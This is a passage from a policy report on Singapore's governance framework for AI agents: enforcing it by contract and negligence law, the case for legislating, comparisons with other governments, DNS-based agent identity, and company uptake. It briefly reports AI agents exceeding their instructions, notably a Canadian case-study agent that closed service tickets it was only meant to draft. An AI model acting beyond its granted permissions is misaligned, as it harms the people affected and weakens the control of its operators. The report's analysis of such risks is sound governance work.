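PYMNTS describes MAS as "asking banks" to check agents in this way, but Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future rules. It therefore carries less regulatory weight than the October guidelines, even though it gives banks far more detail about agents. The 2027 consultation would be an obvious time to bring the two together.

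### Rules for the government's own agents

Singapore's government can bind its own staff without a statute. Public agencies already follow a central instruction manual, IM8, when they buy, run and secure digital systems. GovTech likewise set an internal rule when it introduced coding agents in 2025, keeping them off critical infrastructure. Its employees had to follow that rule, while companies could treat similar advice from IMDA as optional.

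GovTech's planned registry could also make it routine to link each AI agent to whoever is responsible for it, as IMDA advises. If every government agency has to use the registry, the public sector will have a firmer rule than private companies do.

Internal rules bind officials as employees, but a citizen generally can't sue an agency for breaking its own manual. If an AI agent mishandles someone's application for social assistance, that person would have to appeal, complain or find a breach of some other law. With a public register of agents, they could at least find out whom to ask, but GovTech's register is internal.

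### Procurement and private contracts

A government can also make guidance binding through its purchasing contracts. A ministry could refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor limits the agent's permissions, keeps logs and commissions a test from one of Singapore's accredited firms. These requirements would become contract terms, and the ministry could withhold payment if the vendor didn't meet them. This suits a small jurisdiction, because a vendor that won't redesign its product for the whole market may still do so for a large customer.

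Government contracts can make voluntary guidance binding. NIST's SP 800-171 sets out security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. NIST can't force a private company to follow them, but the US Department of Defense writes them into its contracts, so a company that wants the work has to comply.

The Agentic Framework isn't ready for a contract in its present form. If a ministry required a vendor to "follow the framework", the vendor could reply that it had considered each suggestion and rejected half of them. The ministry would have to turn the advice into terms that somebody can check:

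| Advice in the framework | Term a buyer could enforce |
|---|---|
| Ask a person to approve irreversible actions | No payment above $500 without approval from a named officer |
| Log what the agent does | Keep complete logs for 12 months and hand them over within two days |
| Test before launch | Run 300 varied cases and report every failure |
| Review after changes | Give 14 days' notice before replacing the model |

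The numbers are illustrative, and each buyer would choose its own. But once several large buyers chose similar numbers, vendors would probably build to them for all customers.

Private companies can also make voluntary guidance binding on each other through contracts. The card networks already require shops to follow a detailed security standard, PCI DSS, through their contracts with shops' banks and the banks' contracts with shops. Visa and Mastercard helped write SAFR, so they know how they might add similar checks on agents to their own rules. A shop that wanted to accept cards would then have little choice but to comply, even if parliament didn't require the checks.

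Contracts mainly protect the people who sign them. The person who lost a place on the Australian gym's waitlist had no contract with whoever deployed the agent, and better terms between the deployer and its vendor would not have changed that.

### Would a court use the framework?

Someone without a contract may be able to sue a company for negligence, but they must show that it owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care. To decide what was reasonable, a court can weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Published guidance is useful evidence on both sides of that comparison because it shows that people in the field knew of the risk and that a precaution was available.

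IMDA has told companies since January that irreversible actions may need human approval, and since May it has preferred system limits to prompts. If the retailer in the earlier example gave its refund agent unlimited access to a payment account and relied on an instruction in its prompt to prevent misuse, the retailer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss. A retailer that had capped payments, tested the agent and kept good logs would have a much better defence, although following guidance doesn't guarantee that a judge will find the company careful.

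*Law at the Speed of AI* adds that a company can't excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. After several published cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer ought to know that its own agent might too.

The paper cites a 2024 Canadian ruling, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice about fares. In *Mobley v Workday*, an American court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that an AI screening vendor had acted as an agent of the employers it served. These decisions suggest that blaming the AI is a poor defence, but they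 don't bind Singapore's judges or show how a court would treat IMDA's framework.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price and that the exchange wanted to undo as a mistake. The judges looked at what the winning side's programmer knew when writing the program, which made sense because it always did the same thing in the same situation. That approach would work badly for an AI agent, whose developer may not be able to predict what it will do. A court would probably have to look at how the deployer limited and supervised the agent, both of which the framework covers.

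When Cai asked what standard of care applies to deployers, MDDI responded in August with the framework's main recommendations. A claimant's lawyer could cite that exchange to argue that the government regards following them as proper care. The deployer's lawyer would answer that a voluntary document full of options sets no standard, and a judge could reasonably agree with either.

### Should Singapore legislate now?

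The case for waiting to legislate is strongest for technical controls. IMDA's January framework did not favour either limits in the prompt or limits in the system. If parliament had copied it into law, a company could have met its legal duty with a prompt that an attacker can bypass, and legislators would have had to amend the law four months later. The EU had to postpone most of its duties for high-risk AI while its standards were unfinished. Fixed rules can also favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork.

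Some people who work on agents think new law is the wrong priority. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of identity codes for companies, argues that agent payments need established legal principles translated into technical practice more than they need new ones. Part of its remedy is verified identity for organisations, which is GLEIF's own line of work, but SAFR rests on a similar idea.

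Critics of voluntary rules worry about the people AI agents harm. In Singapore, those people can still rely on contracts, negligence and statutes that apply to everyone, but in practice the remedy may be worth very little. A customer who loses $300 won't pay a lawyer to find out whether the shop, its software vendor or the model's developer was at fault. The evidence is in logs that the company controls, and the framework doesn't require the company to keep them or show them to anyone.

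*Law at the Speed of AI* calls this a "legal attribution gap" because existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a person or company, and machine-readable legal instruments that the system checks before each act. That would be a large system to build, and the paper lists testing it in practice as an open question. The paper also argues that strict liability, which makes a deployer pay even if it took reasonable care, could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the exposure.

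Parliament could impose a few binding duties without passing a detailed AI act. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on agents that act for people on large online platforms. Simmons & Simmons report that it would require the agents' providers to register, keep real-time records and avoid benefiting themselves at the user's expense. These duties put few limits on how providers build agents, so a new model or a better safeguard wouldn't make them obsolete.

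Singapore could apply the same reasoning to its own framework. The advice on controls changed a great deal between January and May, but the framework still said that somebody must answer for each agent and that people should be told when they are dealing with one. A short law could require deployers to disclose an agent, name who answers for it, keep its logs, and give the relevant ones to anyone it has harmed. IMDA could keep revising the rest every few months. The law would add little work for careful companies, since they should be doing these things already, and it would give the ministry the evidence it needs to judge whether existing measures work.

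## Have other governments and standards bodies taken up these ideas?

Canada, Britain, China and the United States all published documents on AI agents in the four months after Singapore launched the Agentic Framework. Much of their advice is similar: limit what an agent can access, record what it does and hold a person responsible for its actions. But none of the four mentions Singapore's framework in its main document. The clearest signs of uptake are in texts that Singapore helps to write, such as those of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

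### Four tests of influence

Since resemblance alone proves little, four tests help to separate influence from independent convergence:

- **Later date:** Did the document appear after 22 January 2026, when Singapore released version 1.0?
- **Citation:** Do its authors name Singapore's framework?
- **Borrowed wording or structure:** Does it share features that two authors would be unlikely to choose independently?
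- **Presence in the drafting:** Did Singapore's officials help to write it?

The date can only rule influence out. A citation is easy to check, though authors sometimes cite documents they barely used.

Similar wording is evidence of borrowing only if the shared features are distinctive. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* lists some of the framework's risk factors: the domain, access to sensitive data and external systems, the scope and reversibility of actions, autonomy, and task complexity. If a foreign checklist had the same factors in the same order, it would be hard to explain as coincidence. Shared advice on least privilege is not evidence of borrowing, because security engineers were giving it decades before anyone built these agents.

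Singapore's presence in the drafting shows that it had a chance to shape a text, but is weaker evidence that anyone else found its ideas persuasive.

A document that doesn't cite Singapore counts against influence, and it counts for more if the authors credit their other sources generously.

### Canada's guide for public servants

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026 for federal employees, adds two principles to Canada's existing advice on generative AI. Bounded autonomy means setting tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. Recoverability means staff can pause or stop an agent and return the affected systems to a safe state.

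Canada's guidance is more specific than Singapore's on some points. Under Canada's guidance, departments should pause, reassign or deactivate an employee's agents when that employee leaves. Experts should also periodically do an agent's work by hand and compare the results. This comparison would help a company in Singapore interpret its reviewers' override rates.

One of Canada's case studies also shows why a list of permissions can be misleading. An agent meant only to draft replies to service requests starts closing them during a busy period, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a request as resolved. Canada's solution is to block the agent from changing a request's status and pause it if it tries.

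Canada's guide does not mention Singapore in its text or references. The references include NIST's risk framework, the British government's AI playbook, an article of the EU AI Act and Microsoft's advice on prompt injection. The guide also differs from Singapore's framework in structure, arranging its advice by what staff should do before, during and after using an agent.

Singapore first asks companies to assess and "bound" the risks by limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, which is close to what Canada means by "bounded autonomy". But "bound" is an ordinary word, so its use in both places is weak evidence that either government borrowed from the other.

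### The British regulators' paper

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. *The Future of Agentic AI*, which the DRCF published on 31 March 2026, explores possible developments and doesn't set policy.

The regulators' main argument is that agents already fall under existing law. They give the example of a retailer's customer-service agent, which could concern all four of them at once:

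| What the agent does | Regulator that may take an interest |
|---|---|
| Decides alone whether to offer a customer credit | Information Commissioner's Office |
| Recommends insurance | Financial Conduct Authority |
| Searches other shops' websites for alternatives | Ofcom |
| Affects whether a customer can get a refund | Competition and Markets Authority |

Some of DRCF's advice resembles Singapore's. DRCF says companies should set clear thresholds for when an agent has to ask for approval, and keep agents from asking so often that people agree automatically, which it calls "consent fatigue".

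None of the 134 footnotes in DRCF's paper cites the Agentic Framework. The nearest is a link to a case study from the Bank of Singapore. Because the paper cites so many other sources, including a 2023 OpenAI paper on governing agents and a British government explainer, this omission is the strongest evidence against the framework's influence on any of the larger governments. DRCF had also sought public views in autumn 2025, before Singapore published anything under the framework's name.

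Shared sources explain the resemblance better. DRCF takes its levels of autonomy from a 2025 paper by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the same work, and IMDA credits the institute for the scale of human involvement it uses. IMDA and DRCF also refer to the World Economic Forum's work on agents.

### China's implementation guide

Three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and the other two agencies oversee economic planning and industry, respectively.

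*China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from Geopolitechs, includes a full translation of China's guidelines on agents. The guidelines carry out the "AI+" policy of August 2025, which set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and other new AI applications by 2027. Much of the text promotes agents in 19 areas, from farming to the courts.

The rest deals with control. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require companies to file details, pass tests and recall faulty products. Companies that make agents for office work or entertainment will mostly assess themselves.

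China also wants clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. These categories closely match the tiers that Dayos, the Singapore automation company, used to sort its IT tickets. China and Dayos faced the same problem and seem to have arrived at similar solutions independently. IMDA published the Dayos case study in version 1.5 of the framework about two weeks after the Chinese guidelines came out, so China can't have copied the tiers from there, and Dayos had presumably sorted its tickets before the guidelines were published.

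HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a notice from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts China's "top-down" method with Singapore's "bottom-up" one. The translated guidelines do not mention Singapore. This is weaker evidence against Singapore's influence than the DRCF's silence, because Chinese ministries base their guidelines on national policy and would probably not credit a foreign framework even if they had used it.

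China is also trying to set norms abroad, so Singapore is competing with a much larger government for the same audience. By mid-July, China had a series of national standards on how agents connect and work together, which MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains. On 17 July, the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations proposed an international initiative on agents at a conference in Shanghai. It covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*.

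### American work on standards

On 5 February, two weeks after Singapore's launch, NIST published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can identify its agents, control their access, log what they do and link them to particular users.

The paper came out late enough that it could have drawn on the foreign framework, but two weeks is very little time to absorb one. NIST was also working on agents before the framework came out. In August 2025 it proposed security guidelines for several kinds of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

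Booth and colleagues don't mention Singapore. They start from existing technical standards such as OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives pieces of software cryptographic identities. IMDA added advice on cryptographic identity in May, three months later. If one agency borrowed the idea from the other, it was probably IMDA, though both could have taken it from ordinary security practice.

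The US agency NIST received over 600 formal responses to its paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), while IMDA reports feedback from more than 60 companies on its framework. Institutions have a practical reason to respond to NIST because its standards may later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' expectations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Few firms outside Singapore have the same reason to comment on IMDA's text.

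### Australia and Japan

Australia's cyber agency wrote the joint security guidance on agents that New Zealand also published in May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists the six agencies involved, which come from five countries, not including Singapore. The state government of New South Wales has its own guide for public agencies, *AI agent usage and deployment guidance*, which emphasizes deciding when people need to intervene and regularly reviewing what agents produce.

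Japan's clearest link with Singapore on agents is through research. A member of Japan's AI Safety Institute contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and the two countries' institutes have tested agents together. This cooperation doesn't show that Japan has adopted Singapore's guidance.

### How the governments compare

| Document | Later date? | Cites the framework? | Distinctive wording or structure? | Singapore in the drafting? |
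|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's guide, May | Yes | No | One similar term | No sign of it |
| British regulators' paper, March | Yes, but work began in 2025 | No | No, and the two have sources in common | No sign of it |
| China's guidelines, May | Yes | No | No | No sign of it |
| NIST's concept paper, February | Yes, by two weeks | No | No | No sign of it |
| Five-country security guidance, May | Yes | Not established | Not established | No |
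| Hong Kong's guidance, August | Yes | No | Three approval checkpoints in the same order | No sign of it |

Hong Kong's three checkpoints are still the best textual evidence that another government used Singapore's framework, though they don't prove it.

Officials sometimes read foreign guidance without citing it, so Singapore may have had influence that citations don't show. A Canadian or British official could resolve this by saying which texts were considered during drafting. Until one does, Singapore can reasonably claim that larger governments reached similar conclusions, but not that they followed its lead.

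### Was it the world's first?

MDDI's claim in January covered only comprehensive guides for enterprises, but it became broader as others repeated it. Computer Weekly's headline, *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*, omits both "comprehensive" and the reference to enterprises. Conventus Law's *Singapore’s Framework For Agentic AI Systems* is more careful, calling the framework "one of the first comprehensive policy responses worldwide".

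The broad version is wrong or at least very hard to defend, because several organisations had already covered parts of the subject:

| Earlier work | Year | Why it doesn't refute MDDI's narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper on governing agents | 2023 | A company wrote it |
| ITU standard F.748.46 | 2025 | It covers how to evaluate agents |
| NIST's proposed guidelines | 2025 | They were a proposal about security |

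The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out requirements and evaluation methods for agents in F.748.46, according to ITU's *AI Agents*.

The narrow version of the claim is better supported, because none of these earlier texts is a government's general guide for companies that deploy agents, covering risk, accountability, technical controls and users together. But "comprehensive" has no agreed meaning, so MDDI could probably defend the claim against almost any rival.

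Whether Singapore's framework was the first matters less to its influence than MDDI's press release implies. If other governments had copied the framework, it would hardly matter whether an earlier text existed. Most have shown no sign of copying it, so being first has so far brought Singapore more publicity than imitators.

### ASEAN

Singapore's earlier frameworks had much more influence in Southeast Asia. In February 2024, ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics. Its recommendations have the same four parts as Singapore's 2020 framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders.

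ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in January 2025. The extension covers nine subjects, including accountability, data, content provenance and AI for the public good. Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI covers the same nine, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

ASEAN took about four years to adapt the 2020 framework but only about eight months to adapt the one for generative AI.

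Both guides came out before January 2026, so they reflect Singapore's general ideas about AI, not its advice on agents. Singapore will have a good opportunity to repeat the process when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. The country plans to strengthen the region's ability to govern and test AI, including through the adoption of international standards, according to AsiaOne.

Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, as MDDI notes. An ASEAN guide to agents would therefore automatically pass the test of presence, and probably the test of borrowed structure. It would show that Singapore had persuaded its neighbours to sign a text, which is easier than persuading them to change their domestic policies.

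The members' later actions would be better evidence. Vietnam has a binding AI law and Malaysia is preparing a bill, so their regulators will have to decide how to treat agents anyway. If Vietnam's central bank accepted reports from a common ASEAN testing tool for banks' payment agents, for example, Singapore's work would affect what companies have to do. Merely posting the guide on ministries' websites would change much less.

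### The proposed ISO/IEC testing standard

Singapore's proposal for a standard on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-8, has a harder route to adoption than an ASEAN guide. National experts comment on successive drafts and can rewrite them. To become a full international standard, the draft needs approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.

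A published standard would be stronger evidence of uptake than a citation, because dozens of countries would have examined the text and most of those voting would have accepted it. For now, the proposal shows only what Singapore is offering, since Singapore put it forward.

Even if the vote succeeds, the final text might contain little of Singapore's original, so someone would have to compare it with the toolkits, as IsecT did for the device-label standard. The proposal also covers generative AI in general, so it may not settle how to test the steps an agent takes.

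Singapore could propose a separate part on agents or try to add them to this one. Adding them might delay the whole standard, because countries still disagree about what an agent is. A separate part could start later without holding up the tests that are already fairly mature.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on which AI safety problems researchers should tackle first. It came out in July, after a scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in May, and updates a 2025 edition. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

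The lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The steering committee included the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, and Lee Wan Sie of IMDA. Other IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing and run the secretariat.

For the first time, the report has a companion volume on managing the risks of agents. Its writers drew on academic research, governance frameworks and what leading developers told them about their own practices. They settled on ten principles:

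| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, stability when several agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility, human oversight |

Traceable identity means that people can connect an action to a known agent and to whoever is responsible for that agent. The main report also treats this as a research topic and calls for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents. That fits IMDA's view that nobody has fully solved the problem. Some of the other principles are easier to apply because companies already have tools for them, but interactions between agents need much more research.

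The Consensus passes all four tests. It came after version 1.0, discusses Singapore's approach alongside those of the United States, China and the European Union, and repeats IMDA's categories for human approval. IMDA staff also helped organise and write it.

But that is easier to achieve here than it sounds. A scientist who contributes to a list of research priorities hasn't committed a government or a company to anything, and the report describes itself as a scientific document, not policy. Singapore also chose to host the meeting and supplied the secretariat, so it would be surprising if its ideas were missing.

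The list of contributors is more impressive, and few governments could get everyone on it to work on one text about agents. It includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Government bodies from Britain, South Korea, Japan, India and the EU also took part, as did a research academy under China's industry ministry.

No American government agency appears on the list, so the Consensus lacks the support of a state that Finnemore and Sikkink would probably consider essential. American companies may bring some of the ideas back to the United States, but they can't speak for their government.

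| Collective text | Later date? | Cites Singapore? | Borrowed wording or structure? | Singapore in the drafting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guides, 2024 and 2025 | Only later than Singapore's general and generative AI frameworks | Not established | Yes, the same main headings | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposed April 2026 | Yes | Not established | Yes, it builds on Singapore's toolkits | Yes |
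| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, the categories for human approval | Yes |

Other governments and standards bodies are evidently much more likely to take up Singapore's ideas when its officials take part in the discussions. That favours a small government with skilled staff, but those staff have to attend the meetings and write the drafts year after year.

### Identifying agents through domain names

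IMDA is also exploring a route that depends less on other governments. When somebody types the name of a website, the domain name system (DNS) finds the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. The owner of a domain name can also publish other information under that name.

AsiaOne reports that IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to see whether DNS can be adapted to identify and verify agents across platforms. GoDaddy sells domain names, Infoblox sells software for managing DNS, and Cloudflare and Google run large DNS services.

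Email offers a good model for how this could work. Many companies already publish a cryptographic key in DNS so that others can check that a message really came from their domain. Suppose a shop with the domain shop.example wants an agent to order stock from a supplier. A similar system might work like this:

1. The shop gives the agent a name, such as orders.shop.example.
2. It publishes a public key under that name and lets the agent use the matching private key.
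3. The agent signs its order with the private key.
4. The supplier looks up the name in DNS, finds the public key and checks the signature.
5. When the shop retires the agent, it deletes the entry.

If the signature matches, the supplier knows that the order came from something with the right key and that the owner of shop.example has vouched for it. Nobody needs to build a new global registry, since DNS already reaches every country.

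The supplier couldn't rely on the domain alone, because a fraudster can register a name that looks like the shop's, and a domain doesn't always reveal which company or person owns it. Estonia's planned codes would identify who is behind an agent more reliably, because they would link it to a person or company that the state has identified.

A valid signature also wouldn't show how much the agent may spend. The shop could publish a spending limit or attach a signed mandate to each order, but suppliers would need a common way to read it. If a thief stole the private key, every order the thief signed would look genuine until the shop removed the key's DNS record. Some suppliers might accept the stolen key for another hour after that if the shop let computers keep temporary copies of the record for that long.

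Publishing an entry for every agent might also reveal how a company organises its business, or give attackers a list of targets. It would make more sense to publish names only for agents that deal with outsiders.

DNS could fill a gap that NIST has left for later. Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't cover a supplier that receives an order from an unknown shop's agent. Several respondents to DRCF's call for views, including British companies, supported "Know Your Agent" checks on an agent's identity, intent and permissions.

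China is developing its own approach, with guidelines issued in May that propose platforms where agents would register, receive a digital identity and declare what they can do. If Chinese agents used one system and American agents another, a company trading with both would have to support two sets of checks. Jasmin Lau told parliament that Singapore wants agents to work across platforms without creating "walled gardens", so Singapore has a reason to look for a method that both China and the United States could accept.

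IMDA and its partners are still exploring whether the idea would work. They would need to agree on a format, test it between companies and decide who investigates abuse. For wide adoption, they would probably also need the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the technical standards for DNS. Engineers take part in it as individuals and countries have no votes, so Singapore would not have the formal equality with other countries that it has in ISO.

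The four companies could also build a working method into their own products without waiting for a standard. This could spread the method much faster than a government framework would, but it would give the companies most of the control. GoDaddy would also earn money if agents needed more domain names. IMDA could protect smaller firms by asking its partners to let each company name as many agents as it likes under a domain it already owns, which DNS allows at little or no extra cost.

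## Do companies follow the frameworks?

Companies that work on AI agents evidently know about Singapore's Agentic Framework. More than 60 commented on it, and 14 case studies in version 1.5 describe how organisations build, use or test agents. But none of them describes anyone changing a practice because of the framework, and many of the other figures are counts of companies that helped write or promote Singapore's tools.

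"Following" a framework can mean doing what it advises, or doing so because of the advice. A retailer that capped its agent's refunds in 2025 matched the advice Singapore's IMDA gave later, but it would have done the same if IMDA had published nothing. The cap benefits customers either way, but Singapore can claim influence only if its advice was part of the reason for it.

### A ladder of adoption

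A company can take up a framework in steps. Each generally costs more than the one before and tells an outsider more.

| Step | What it would mean for the retailer's refund agent |
|---|---|
| Knowing | A manager reads the framework or comments on it |
| Citing | The retailer says publicly that it supports the framework |
| Mapping | Staff list each piece of advice beside the control that meets it |
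| Changing a practice | The retailer moves its refund limit from the prompt to the payment system because IMDA recommends system limits |
| Being tested by an outsider | A testing firm tries to get past the limit |
| Publishing failures | The retailer reports how often the agent paid the wrong amount, and in how many runs |

Companies can skip steps. The property company CDL let Knovel test its system for leaks, and could have done so without comparing any controls with the framework.

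### What Singapore's numbers count

| Figure | What it counts | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 companies, 2022 | Interest in the AI Verify pilot | Knowing |
| Over 60 general members, 2023 | Membership of the AI Verify Foundation at its launch | Citing, at most |
| Over 60 companies, January to May 2026 | Feedback on the Agentic Framework | Knowing |
| 14 case studies, May 2026 | Organisations' accounts of their own agents or tests | Practices that match the advice |
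| IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, May 2026 | IMDA's own application of the framework | Nothing about uptake by companies |
| 30 applications, by May 2026 | Tests through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Being tested by an outsider |
| Over 20 deployers and testers, by October 2026 | Consultation on the Agent Testing Kit | Knowing |
| Five firms, October 2026 | Accredited testers | The supply of testing, not the demand for it |

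The feedback figure mostly measures interest among specialists. IMDA credits 62 names under "Industry", including banks, cloud providers and consultancies, but also Interpol and several professional bodies. Many of the smaller firms sell AI security, testing or governance, so unlike an ordinary retailer, they had a commercial reason to read the document.

The 60 commenters are also a small group. According to Kyodo News PR Wire's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*, an IMDA report found that 14.5 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5 per cent of larger ones used AI in 2024. In its *NAIS update*, a 2026 revision of the national AI strategy, the Singapore government plans to help 10,000 smaller firms put AI into regular use over three years. Even if all 60 commenters followed every recommendation, that would be little evidence of what those 10,000 firms will do.

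Small firms may never read the framework. Arisa Siong, IMDA's director of tech policy, told Technology Magazine (2026) that smaller companies often lack specialists and rely heavily on "generic vendor assurances". The framework would have to reach them through their suppliers. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, so a safer default in its agents could affect more companies than all the feedback IMDA received. None of Singapore's figures would measure that effect, and Workday's case study covers only the agents the company uses internally.

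Download counts would also be a weak measure, because someone can download a toolkit without testing anything with it. The AI Verify Foundation's resource library doesn't list download counts for its toolkits.

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which IMDA lists as further reading, surveyed more than 3,000 business and technology leaders in 24 countries in the second half of 2025. Only about one in five said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The figure is rough because respondents judged their own companies and Deloitte sells advice on governance. The survey also predates the Agentic Framework, so it can't measure the framework's effect.

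### Support in words

At the January launch, Google said it looked forward to "contributing best practices", Computer Weekly reported. In that statement, Google offered to help write the guidance but did not promise to follow it.

Members of the AI Verify Foundation make similar statements. The foundation began with seven premier members and more than 60 general ones, according to TechNode Global. In the foundation's *What our general members say*, most companies describe their values or products. Amdocs, a software company, says it will build the AI Verify toolkit into its services. That would be a change in practice, but the page doesn't show whether it happened. AI Verify also predates the Agentic Framework, so joining the foundation shows support for testing AI in general.

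Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises companies to review their agents against the framework, look for gaps and update their policies and training. This shows that lawyers take the framework seriously, but not how many companies acted on the advice.

### Turning advice into a checklist

At least one compliance vendor has mapped the framework for its customers. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* divides version 1.5 into 18 risks and 94 controls, counting a control once for each risk it appears under. Human approval, for example, appears under at least six risks.

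LatticeFlow AI's version is also firmer than IMDA's original. IMDA says organisations "should consider" an agent identity that others can verify cryptographically, while LatticeFlow AI tells them to give each agent one. A company using the product might therefore treat this option as a requirement, making the framework more demanding than IMDA intended.

However, the product doesn't yet link any of these controls to a test that an agent could pass or fail. A company could tick "least-privilege access" while its agent still had access to the whole customer database. The page is evidence that a vendor saw a market for the framework, but it doesn't show how many customers use it.

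### Did the framework change anything at GovTech?

Of the 14 case studies, only GovTech's gives a rollout date, so it offers a simple test of cause and effect. In October 2025, GovTech gave its employees two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and limited the tools and systems the agents could use. IMDA published version 1.0 three months later.

The published framework therefore can't have caused those restrictions. If anything, GovTech's rollout probably influenced the framework. IMDA suggests staging a rollout by users, tools and systems, as GovTech did. It also credits GovTech as a contributor and draws on GovTech's risk framework for agents. But both agencies may have been following ordinary software practice, since companies often release a new product to a small group first.

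The dates don't rule out that IMDA shared its ideas with GovTech before publication. But that would show two agencies in one government working together, not that a company read public guidance and acted on it.

GovTech made its later decisions after version 1.0 of the framework came out, so the framework could have influenced them. GovTech added a third coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. It also let users run agents in a sealed part of their computers, where the agents could carry out some commands without needing approval each time. This reduced the strain on the people approving commands, which is one of the concerns in the framework. But IMDA attributes the change to what GovTech learned in the first phase.

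Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) tells clients that the case studies demonstrate "how organisations have operationalised the framework". GovTech's dates contradict this claim for its first phase. The AI Verify Foundation more cautiously says the cases show how organisations "can" put the recommendations into practice.

Other case studies fit the careful wording too:

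- **MSD**, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels and reviews the more independent ones more strictly. By default, it confines agents inside a vendor's software to that vendor's own system.
- **Bank of Singapore**, part of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. Staff check the figures and approve the memo.
- **Stability Solutions**, a blockchain company, has employees vet messages from outsiders before its public-facing agent sees them.

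These are sensible controls, and they match IMDA's advice. But none of the companies describes what it did before, so a reader can't tell whether the framework changed anything. MSD was also still building the automatic checks it wants in place before it allows the most autonomous agents, and the payments company Ant International was still trialling its method for designing them.

### Why volunteered cases look good

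IMDA invites organisations to submit case studies that demonstrate part of the framework, and promises to acknowledge contributors. A company with good controls gains publicity by taking part, but one whose agent has just leaked its customer list has good reason to stay quiet.

This selection bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents and 100 of them have good controls. If ten of those 100 volunteer as case studies and only one of the other 900 does, then 10 of the 11 published cases (91 per cent) will show good controls, compared with 10 per cent of all the companies.

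Companies also choose what to include in their case studies. Dayos reports how much money its agent saved, and Cyber Sierra says its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. No case study in the framework includes an error rate.

The AI Verify Foundation collects stories about its older toolkit in a similar way. In a questionnaire, it asks users why demonstrating trustworthy AI is important, how AI Verify helps them do it and whether they would recommend it. These questions invite praise, but the foundation also asks what difficulties users had and what, if anything, their company did after using the toolkit. Honest answers to that last question would be evidence of changed practice, especially if the foundation also published answers from companies that changed nothing.

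The case studies can't show how common good practice is, but they are still useful. A company that wants to know how to limit a payroll agent can learn from Terminal 3 whether or not Terminal 3 is typical.

### How many companies have let an outsider test their agents?

The Sandbox's 30 tests are better evidence than statements of support, because the companies let somebody look for faults in their applications. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the applications came from 14 sectors and 12 places, but only a minority of them seem to have been agents.

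The first 17 probably came from the 2025 pilot, which paired 16 testers with 17 deployers of generative AI, according to PR Newswire. The foundation's latest group adds 13, for a total of 30. Its short descriptions mention agents for only two of those 13, a hiring assistant from impress.ai and accounting software from Earlybird AI. The foundation calls CDL's system a chatbot, although IMDA calls the same system agentic. Most of the other systems answer questions for customers, doctors, lawyers or students.

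The tests also predate the Agent Testing Kit, and a company could take part without having read the Agentic Framework.

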